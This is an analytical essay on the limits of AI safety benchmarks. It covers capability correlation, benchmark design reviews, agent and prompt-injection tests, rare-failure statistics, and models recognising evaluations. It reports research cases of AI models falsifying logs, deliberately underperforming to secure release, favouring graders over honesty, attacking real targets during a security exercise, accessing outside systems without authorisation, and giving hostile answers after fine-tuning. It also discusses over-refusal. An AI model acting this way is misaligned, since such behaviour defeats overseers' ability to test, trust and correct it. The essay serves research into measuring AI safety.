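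The advice to seek low correlations needs qualifying, because a benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero. The paper accepts that a low correlation is little evidence of quality. Correlations also change. According to a companion post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, TruthfulQA appeared to track scale less closely among weaker models, and sycophancy may follow the same pattern. The post limits its argument to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. It excludes diagnostic tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, which may be meant to track capability.

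Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory, by which they mean chains of abstract argument about what deep learning systems will do, is a counterproductive guide to research. In support, they list plausible arguments for and against working on each topic, then report correlations with capability that the arguments had not settled. They have a fair point about resistance to attacks, where an older language test correlated with capability at 0.82 and newer jailbreak tests correlated negatively. But they wrote the lists themselves and didn't ask any theorists to forecast the correlations, so they haven't measured how well theorists predict.

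#### Later evidence

Newer studies address slightly different questions but support the finding that some safety benchmarks track capability and others don't. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation depended on the metric in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what an agent did and judge whether it was unsafe. The models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records they recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from small groups.

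The best evidence that safetywashing is still a risk comes from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks the stereotyped person shows bias. Others do contain the answer and serve as a control. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on the control questions, and complained that Google DeepMind had reported those scores as a safety result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) tested 53 models and found that BBQ accuracy ranked them more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Developers don't seem to have changed how they report bias much, despite two years of published warnings.

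### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Correlations can show that a benchmark tracks the wrong thing but not how it was designed, so Yu and colleagues read the papers that introduced 210 safety benchmarks. They searched leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with a preprint library, for "benchmark" combined with words such as "safety", "fairness" and "red teaming". They then checked by hand that each paper introduced a safety benchmark, and classified the benchmarks in batches. After 160 they had stopped finding new patterns, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find the main kinds of fault, but the sample doesn't include every safety benchmark, and they describe the exact counts as indicative.

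| Design choice | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only for known risks, in ways fixed beforehand | 170 |
| Use pass or fail rates as the main or only result | 166 |
| Test a single exchange with the model | 143 |
| Base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones | 36 |
| Justify those levels of seriousness by citing research, standards or policies | 14 |

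Only two of the benchmarks could reveal unforeseen risks. Yu and colleagues also describe how a social worry becomes a set of prompts, the prompts produce answers, and the answers become a number. Each step can lose something. For example, if a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether its users encounter half as much harm.

One complaint is that safety benchmarks don't assess risk as engineers in older fields do, by estimating both how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. They usually report how often a model failed on prompts that researchers chose. The probability of harm in use also depends on how often people make such requests and on what happens afterwards.

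Some of these choices are defensible. A pass rate is easy to understand, and a fixed set of questions lets people compare models. Testing for known risks is also worthwhile, since they do hurt people. The counts also don't show that safety benchmarks are worse than ordinary ones, because Yu and colleagues did not classify any capability benchmarks in the same way. MNIST, for example, also treats every mistake alike and uses fixed images.

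#### The proposed repairs

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for benchmark makers. On coverage, makers should state which risks they leave out, search actively for new failures, and treat known machine learning problems, such as unfamiliar data, as safety problems. On risk, they should estimate how often a failure would occur in real use, justify their severity scale, and report honest margins of error. The other four recommendations are to define the harm and say whose values were used, record exact versions of everything, test in realistic settings, and revise the benchmark with help from the people affected.

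They demonstrate the recommendation about frequency with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They took the share of harmful prompts it refused on AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark, and combined it with an estimate of how common each kind of content is in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

| Kind of content | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per 100,000 requests |
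|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(The paper's main text swaps the violence and sexual content figures, but its appendix has them the right way round.)

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content look similar, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of almost ten. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, and many real requests for sexual content may be much milder. It also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than many explicit stories.

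In a second demonstration, Yu and colleagues estimate what a hypothetical service with about 3.65 million requests a year might owe for copyright violations. They multiply the number of requests by GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark, the share of requests that attempt a jailbreak (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%) and a typical award of $31,591, which gives roughly $10,000 a year. They admit that the 1% is a stand-in, because nobody knows what share of requests are jailbreaks aimed at copyrighted text. The award figure is also a problem because it is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss needs the ordinary average, which a few awards in the millions would raise, perhaps tenfold.

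Their third example shows how easily a better-grounded number can still mislead. They wrote scenarios about American teenagers' mental health, tested chatbots on them, and estimated the total burden of potential harm from poor answers about suicide attempts. The burden for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times as high as for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. But each model's answers fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The difference comes from ChatGPT's estimated 59% share of teenage users, compared with 3% for Claude. Dividing the published burden by the number of conversations gives OpenAI's model the lower figure. The total might help a regulator decide which company to inspect first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

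### Benchmarks for agents

Most of the benchmarks in that review test what a model says. An agent can also send emails, run code or move money. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 agent benchmarks published from April 2023 to March 2026. Thirty-four put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated setting with simulated or restricted tools. Four used real tools inside closed-off software containers, and only one used live websites.

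A sandbox used to test whether an agent will delete someone's files may not resemble the agent's real job. Li and colleagues think that less realistic settings make agents look safer. They compare a benchmark that uses real tools, where agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks, with an older simulated one, where the failure rate was 23.9%. This comparison is weak because the tasks and models were different, and the 23.9% was for the safest agent in the older study. A proper test would run the same agents on the same tasks in both settings.

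In 28 of the 40 benchmarks, fixed rules decide whether the agent did something unsafe. InjecAgent, for example, hides a malicious instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and checks whether the agent then uses the attacker's tool. Such rules give the same verdict every time, whereas the verdicts of a language model acting as judge can vary. But the rules catch only the actions their designers thought of, so an agent that leaked data by some other route could pass.

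#### Two benchmarks, two orders

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. Two of the models switched order between benchmarks. On InjecAgent, Llama 4 Maverick followed the hidden instructions in 42% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 2%. On ODCV-Bench, which puts an agent under pressure to hit a performance target by breaking rules, Grok broke them in 67% of runs and Llama in 16%. The margins of error don't overlap on either benchmark, so the reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance.

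Li and colleagues calculated Kendall's W for all four rankings. W is 1 when the rankings all agree and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. Here it was 0.10, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory judgments about safety.

The overall figure is less reliable than the example. Ten of the 11 models with complete results scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so it barely ranked them. The results for AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions, are also odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every malicious instruction there and none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues take this as a genuine weakness, since the models came in a similar order across AgentDojo's different settings. But the order would be just as consistent if the scores were reversed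 by mistake. Flipping the AgentDojo scores raises W to roughly 0.5 and puts Grok last on all four benchmarks among those 11 models. Someone needs to check the direction of the scores before relying on the headline result.

Wang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. They ran 18 models on three benchmarks, and the rankings again differed. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first for safety on AgentHarm but next to last on InjecAgent. Testing fewer models could have misled them. With seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm and one R-Judge measure was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 it was 0.02.

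They also dispute that such disagreements are contradictions. Resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful tasks are different abilities, and two valid tests of them can rank models differently. The mistake is to use either as *the* safety score when choosing a model. AgentHarm's safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, whether or not it refuses, so a small model like Llama-3.1-8B might do well partly because it isn't good enough at the task. Researchers working on another benchmark called this "security by incompetence". It is the reverse of safetywashing, because the score would get worse as the model became more capable.

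### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Many of these faults could occur in any benchmark. R-Judge's main metric is an example. It is called F1, and it combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives:

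F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 real models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A spam filter scored in the same way would have the same problem. Small samples, shortcuts and fixed questions that leak into training data are also familiar problems in ordinary benchmarks.

Vague definitions are common outside safety too. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all. Vagueness does more damage in safety, though. Desai and colleagues sorted 56 benchmarks by the quality each is supposed to measure. The capability benchmarks ranked models in much the same order whether they were labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge", so someone who picks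 a poorly defined reasoning test will probably still get roughly the usual ranking. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with one another, so the choice of definition can decide which model ranks first.

Weak correlations don't prove that people disagree about safety, since some of the benchmarks may be bad. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, also found three separate abilities grouped under the name "safety". One of them, strictness in refusing requests, had almost no correlation (0.01) with the ability measured by the TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer benchmarks. Anyone who averages the eight scores has to decide how much weight to give each ability, which more data can't determine.

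Refusals raise the same difficulty. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused every task would score very well on many of them. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the benchmark in Yu and colleagues' first demonstration, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because their companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are accurate for customers who use the filtered service, but they don't measure the model's own behavior. Adding harmless requests to the test would show whether the filters block too much. People would still disagree about how many medical questions it is acceptable to refuse in order to prevent one dangerous answer.

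The labels in a safety benchmark are also open to dispute. One of the developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* said that annotators disagree even in image classification, where the truth is easy to check, and that the problem is larger for safety. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. Hardt's group advises collecting one label per example and labelling more examples, which assumes there is a right answer that annotators sometimes miss. If annotators disagree about what is harmful, collecting more single labels will only measure those annotators' views more precisely.

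## What does testing for safety require that a benchmark does not supply?

When annotators disagree about whether an answer is harmful, somebody has to choose a standard before anyone can compute a score. Testers may also need evidence about failures too rare to show up in a test, and about how a model behaves when its input doesn't look like a test. They also need their tests to keep working after developers have trained models on them. Ordinary benchmarks have milder versions of all these problems, so a defender of benchmarks can fairly ask whether safety testing is a special case.

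### Who decides what counts as safe?

According to Lotfi and colleagues, AI's original question was whether machines can behave intelligently. Nobody agreed on what intelligence is, so researchers chose tasks where success is a matter of fact. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and players know the rules of Go before they start. People now also ask whether machines can behave intelligently "such that" they are aligned, interpretable and safe. Lotfi and colleagues argue that no fact about the task can settle this, because people have to work out the standards together and keep revising them.

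One of their examples is fairness, where they cite a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that reasonable criteria can conflict. The conflict is easy to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a bank's program flags borrowers it expects to default, and the bank checks it on 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who default | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags | 50 | 20 |
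| Flagged people who do default | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Defaulters the program catches | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Reliable borrowers it wrongly flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups, and the program catches the same share of defaulters in each. But a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. As long as the groups default at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three percentages equal across the groups. Anyone who builds a fairness benchmark has to decide which of them to score, and a larger dataset won't make that decision easier.

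Yu and colleagues argue that which model is "better" depends on what is being measured. GPT-5's writing is more coherent than GPT-2's and draws on far more knowledge, so GPT-5 scores higher on ordinary benchmarks. It might rank lower on safety, because it could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't.

One objection is that many safety questions are factual, such as whether an agent deleted a file. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a computer security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Counting those runs doesn't require a theory of human values, even if people disagree about how bad the actions were.

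Lotfi and colleagues accept that some constraints stay factual, naming energy use and speed, but they exclude safety. This seems too sweeping. People had to decide that deleting a file without permission is a failure, just as they had to invent the rules of Go, but whether a system has broken such a rule can still be a factual question.

The meaning of intelligence was contested too, and still is. AlexNet's victory was progress in classifying photographs, but it did not settle what seeing is. Perhaps researchers can likewise score agents on particular acts that nearly everyone thinks are bad, without defining "safe".

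Safety researchers can also avoid defining their broad term, but they gain less by doing so. A machine that reads bank cheques is useful whether or not it is intelligent, so early researchers lost little by not defining intelligence. A low rate of deleted files is also useful to someone worried about losing files. But people mostly want safety scores to help them decide whether to release or trust a system, and for that they have to infer from the particular acts tested whether the system is safe. Lotfi and colleagues point out that decades of use have given people some confidence that capability scores go along with real progress, while safety scores have no such record. This argument is stronger than their claim about a difference in kind, and doesn't depend on it.

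### Failures too rare to see

Even a factual question is hard to answer if the failure hardly ever happens. Suppose testers run an agent 1,000 times, each run independent of the others, and it never deletes a file it shouldn't. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of so clean a result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For *n* clean trials:

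(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

With 1,000 trials the limit is about 0.3%, so a system with a perfect score could still fail up to about 3,000 times in every million uses.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 12,000 (as many as AILuminate's hidden prompts) | 0.025% | 250 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
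| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure. Strictly, they should also start again whenever the developer changes the model.

Safety testing has to account for failures that may be too rare to show up in a benchmark. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would see a one-in-a-million failure about 100 times a day, and some failures are bad enough that once is too often. Someone comparing two image classifiers doesn't have this problem, because both make plenty of mistakes to count, and it doesn't matter when a failure is merely annoying. Engineers in older fields set targets for the probability of a dangerous failure, but a benchmark result describes only the prompts in the test, so Yu and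 colleagues want people to call it an "observed frequency" instead of a probability.

Some developers run large tests. OpenAI took roughly 100,000 chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and had each of five models write a new final reply. A judge built on GPT-5 Thinking, which was also one of the five, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Even if the judge found no cases of one kind in a model's replies, the upper limit on that model's failure rate would be about 30 per million such conversations.

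The grader also makes errors. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, three million trials produce about 3,000 false alarms, and somebody has to read every flagged reply to find out whether any is a real failure. If it misses a fifth of the real failures, the testers need 3.75 million clean trials instead of three million.

#### When use differs from the test

All these figures assume the trials are independent. A thousand runs might consist of 50 prompts with 20 repeats each. If the model does the same thing every time it sees a prompt, the testers have only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 6%.

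They also assume that real use looks like the test. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test left out, and the model fails on 10% of those. Its overall failure rate is then 0.1%, but three million trials without a failure on the other kinds of request would not reveal it. Attackers make this worse because they look for whatever the testers left out.

Anthropic ran into several of these difficulties when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic's Claude models might have had internet access. The scan found three cases of a model getting into a real outside system without authorisation, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. A fourth case turned up in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many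 kinds and found no further cases as serious.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts would be a rate of less than one in 100 million. But most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no chance to do anything of the sort, so they shouldn't count as clean trials. The four cases also weren't independent. They all came from tests built by the same outside partner, and in each one a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet when its instructions said it had no access. One in 47,000 and one in 100 million both accurately describe a search, but neither measures how often such a thing would happen when customers use the model.

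Nobody tests aeroplanes by waiting for three million flights. Testers can search for failures, and a good red team may find in an afternoon what random sampling would miss for years, so safety testing shouldn't rely on random trials alone. But a search isn't a random sample. It doesn't show how common a failure is, and if it finds nothing, that shows only that these testers found nothing. Failure rates still have to be estimated from other data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for auditing systems after release as well as before, since earlier testing can't anticipate every setting. Audits after release supply much better data about use, although by then any failures are happening to real people.

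### When the model suspects a test

An MNIST classifier cannot distinguish a test image from any other image of a digit, so testers can assume, usually without saying so, that it will treat both alike. If a language model can distinguish tests from real use, every test example has a feature that no real example has, and the model's behaviour may depend on that feature. Running more trials doesn't help, because the new trials have the same feature.

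In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. According to the summary in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the models reached up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

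*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with newer tests and newer models. It shows each model 746 transcripts, asks up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally, and counts how many answers point to a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues choose the questions separately for each model, because a model can do badly with wording that suits others. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest within that family.

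Some of models' apparent ability to recognize tests may be fairly superficial. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied the format of a prompt separately from its context. The best openly available model then scored only 0.622, and some models that had looked better than chance did no better than guessing. Those models had apparently learned what benchmark questions look like. Testers can change the formatting, so the problem may be partly fixable for these models.

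A model that can answer questions about tests may still never think about them while it works. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while taking it. UK AISI has looked at what models write while they work, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes its testing of models before release. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as people intend.

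#### What 96% does and doesn't mean

Considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it, and a model that believes it is in a test may still act exactly as it would elsewhere. Some simple algebra separates the two. Suppose a model never suspects a test in real use but does so in a share *s* of test runs, and that suspicion multiplies its failure rate by *k*. Then, if nothing else differs:

failure rate in the test / failure rate in use = (1 − s) + s × k

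With *s* at 0.96, almost everything depends on *k*:

| Effect of suspicion on failures | k | Failure rate in the test, compared with real use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents them all | 0 | One twenty-fifth |
| Cuts them to a fifth | 0.2 | About a quarter |
| Makes no difference | 1 | The same |
| Doubles them | 2 | About double |

AISI's figure is about *s* and gives no information about *k*. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls behaviour "evaluation invariant" if it stays the same whether or not a model suspects a test, and complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes what the model does. The card comes closer to measuring this than AISI's figure does. In 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation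 as a test and that this affected a real choice. But that percentage doesn't show in which direction the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

Several experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. In *Value Leakage* (2026), announcing an evaluation in every prompt greatly reduced a measured bias in almost all the models tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

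peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried one added sentence in a test that tempts a model to cheat. The sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, so *k* was about 0.2, but the previous version's only went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it took a couple of days. Still, a test of Fable 5.1 would have given almost no warning of what Fable 5.2 did.

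The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that openly available reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote about being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* takes its name from the idea that factory workers change their behaviour when researchers watch them. It found that some models try harder to pass when they recognise a test, while others comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing seems to be at stake.

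*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results a lot, and giving it a false purpose made them much worse. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. This suggests that a model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the testers want, which could explain why the other studies disagree so much.

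Models can also mistake reality for a test. AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had targeted real people during a security exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often concluded, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reconstructions of the exercise, it frequently attacked even in cases where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, since the suspicion could be the cause.

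Drivers too know when they are being tested, but a driving test is still useful for licensing because it mainly checks ability, and a candidate who can't park can't pretend to. It is much worse at predicting whether somebody will speed on an empty road, which is why insurers look at accident records. Safety tests often have to predict what a system will do when it is unobserved, rather than measure what it is able to do.

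Testers can at least make their tests look more like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes recent real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model continue them. This should give the model far fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would. It also helps with coverage, because users ask for things no test designer would think of, though it can only cover things that users of an earlier model already did.

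### Training on the test

Developers who find a failure will want to train it away. Training adjusts a model to get more reward on the examples it practises on, so two models that behave identically on those examples get the same reward. A model that has learned never to falsify records would therefore score as well as one that has learned not to falsify them in situations like the training examples. The two differ only in situations that the training left out. If training produces the second kind of model, the failure no longer appears in the training examples, but its cause remains.

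Training models to pass a safety test can make a pass weaker evidence of safety. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and a test catches 90 of those 100 and passes all the sound models. If developers discard the 90 that fail, 10 of the remaining 910 models are faulty, or about 1.1%. If they instead train the 90 on the test until every one passes, they might cure half and teach the other half only to pass. All 1,000 models would then pass the same test, but 55 of them, or 5.5%, would be faulty, which is five times the earlier rate.

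It is hard to find out how often training has the second effect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, compared the released version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a version from late in its capability training, before any safety training. They looked at what the models did in several tests and at how often the models' written reasoning discussed graders, rewards or monitoring, which the paper calls "metagaming".

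| Test | Bad behaviour, before and after | Metagaming, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 95.2% → 0.7% | 54.9% → 2.7% |
| Answering badly on purpose when a high score would block the model's release | 1.7% → 10.8% | 23.5% → 54.5% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell why the result on the log test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The log test alone would make the problem look almost gone, but the other test got worse over the same period, so the later training wasn't a general cure. The comparison can't isolate safety training as the cause of either change.

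*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a more suggestive result. Researchers trained models on made-up documents about how people design evaluations, and the models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without writing anything about being tested. There is little reason to expect documents about test design to make a model safer, so the simpler explanation is that they made the models better at safety tests.

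Defenders of this kind of training have two good replies. First, people fix most things by finding a failure and getting rid of it, and if a model stopped falsifying records in every setting, its users would have no reason to care why. Second, machine learning researchers have long guarded against training on the test by keeping some of the test data hidden.

Hidden data works well for catching a model that has memorised the questions. It works less well for safety testing, because a model that has learned what safety tests are like will probably pass a hidden test of the same sort. The close match between public and private scores on Kaggle is weak evidence against this problem, since both came from the same data. A hidden test of a different sort is much more useful, as the second row of the table shows, at least until developers start training on it too.

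Ordinary benchmarks have this weakness too, but users tend to expose it. A company that trains its coding model narrowly for a benchmark will soon hear from programmers whose code doesn't work. A developer that trains away every safety failure its tests can find is left with the failures they miss, and if those are rare, customers may not report them for a long time either.

### Better tests or another method?

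Kuhn's puzzles are assured of having solutions, and some of these problems seem to have them too. Showing that a failure is rare takes money and many trials. More realistic tests should arouse less suspicion, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. A defender of benchmarks can reasonably say that researchers have only recently started this work, and that early speech recognition tests were crude too.

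It is hard to tell whether a new test is better. To check that a test predicts what a model does when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, researchers need to know how the model behaves at those times. For common behaviour, they can look at records of real use. For a disaster that has never happened, they have nothing to compare the test with, and they can't wait for it to happen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have a similar problem with remedies for metagaming. To check a remedy, they need a trusted way to tell whether the metagaming reasoning has gone or has only become harder to see. They are using the model's written reasoning, while it is still readable, to check other methods of detection.

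The choice between standards of fairness isn't a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. A better test can show a bank how many reliable borrowers its program turns away in each group, but the people responsible still have to decide which differences to accept.

At least one developer already treats its tests as part of a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from misaligned models through eight claims instead of a score. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. The company supports this partly with its alignment tests, but also with its experience of earlier models, the results of designing training adversarially, and an examination of how it trained the current models. Another claim is that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if that claim were wrong. The report lists as a limitation that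 evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Better tests would reduce that doubt, but the claim about safeguards would still need separate evidence.

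## Which safety research works without benchmarks, and how is it judged?

A risk report like Anthropic's needs evidence that leaderboards don't provide, such as evidence about why a model behaved well or whether outsiders interpret the company's private data as the company does. Safety researchers look for it by running controlled experiments, examining models' internals, sending experts into companies, and doing mathematics. None of this work has a top score to beat, so researchers need other ways to choose problems and judge answers.

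### Pleasing the grader

Training scores can't distinguish a model that has become honest from one that does whatever it thinks its automatic grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. For any behaviour *f*, the measure is:

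grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader favours it and leadership opposes it) − (rate of *f* when leadership favours it and the grader opposes it)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without that tool. The researchers compared two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its capability training and before any safety training:

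| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A gap of 78 points is only interesting if it reflects whom the model is trying to please. Højmark and colleagues had to show that it did, much as Kuhn's instrument builder had to show that his numbers were wavelengths. They had no equivalent of optical theory, so they checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

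The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a simpler design that had already failed this check, in which the documents mentioned only one party's preferences. When the documents said that EU law favoured a certain coding style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The measure gave roughly the same reading whichever party the documents described. Documents that gave two parties opposing preferences worked much better. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the researchers had trained the model to please.

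They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to cheat at coding tests. Its average gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

As a side effect, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking in the earlier version of o3 well below its usual rate, probably because they repeatedly mentioned honesty. Comparing the two copies should remove most of this effect, but the researchers can't rule out that one set of documents was more persuasive for some other reason. They tested mainly coding tasks, and the results don't show how the released o3 behaves after safety training.

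This problem came from arguments about what training might produce, and people still disagree about how to define it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers have defined reward-seeking carelessly, and that other motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The grader gap can't distinguish these motives, because a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification would both side with the grader.

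The results could still have counted against the idea that reinforcement learning makes this model more reward-seeking, if the gap had stayed flat during training or grown just as much between parties other than the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the gap rose in contests that involved the grader and changed comparatively little in the others.

Developers usually correct unwanted behaviour by training on more varied examples. If the finding holds up, this remedy is less likely to work, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will do well on those examples too. Developers could also make the new measure unreliable by training models to have a small gap, since a model might learn to disregard documents about graders while still giving graders what they want.

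### A result nobody was looking for

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

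The control experiments make this result useful. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. More surprisingly, neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a security class. So the code alone can't fully explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

Before publishing, the researchers asked colleagues to rate how surprising they would find various possible results, including the real one. The colleagues rated the real result very surprising. They had expected narrow training to have narrow effects, and the result contradicted that expectation, whereas a disappointing benchmark score usually doesn't contradict anything.

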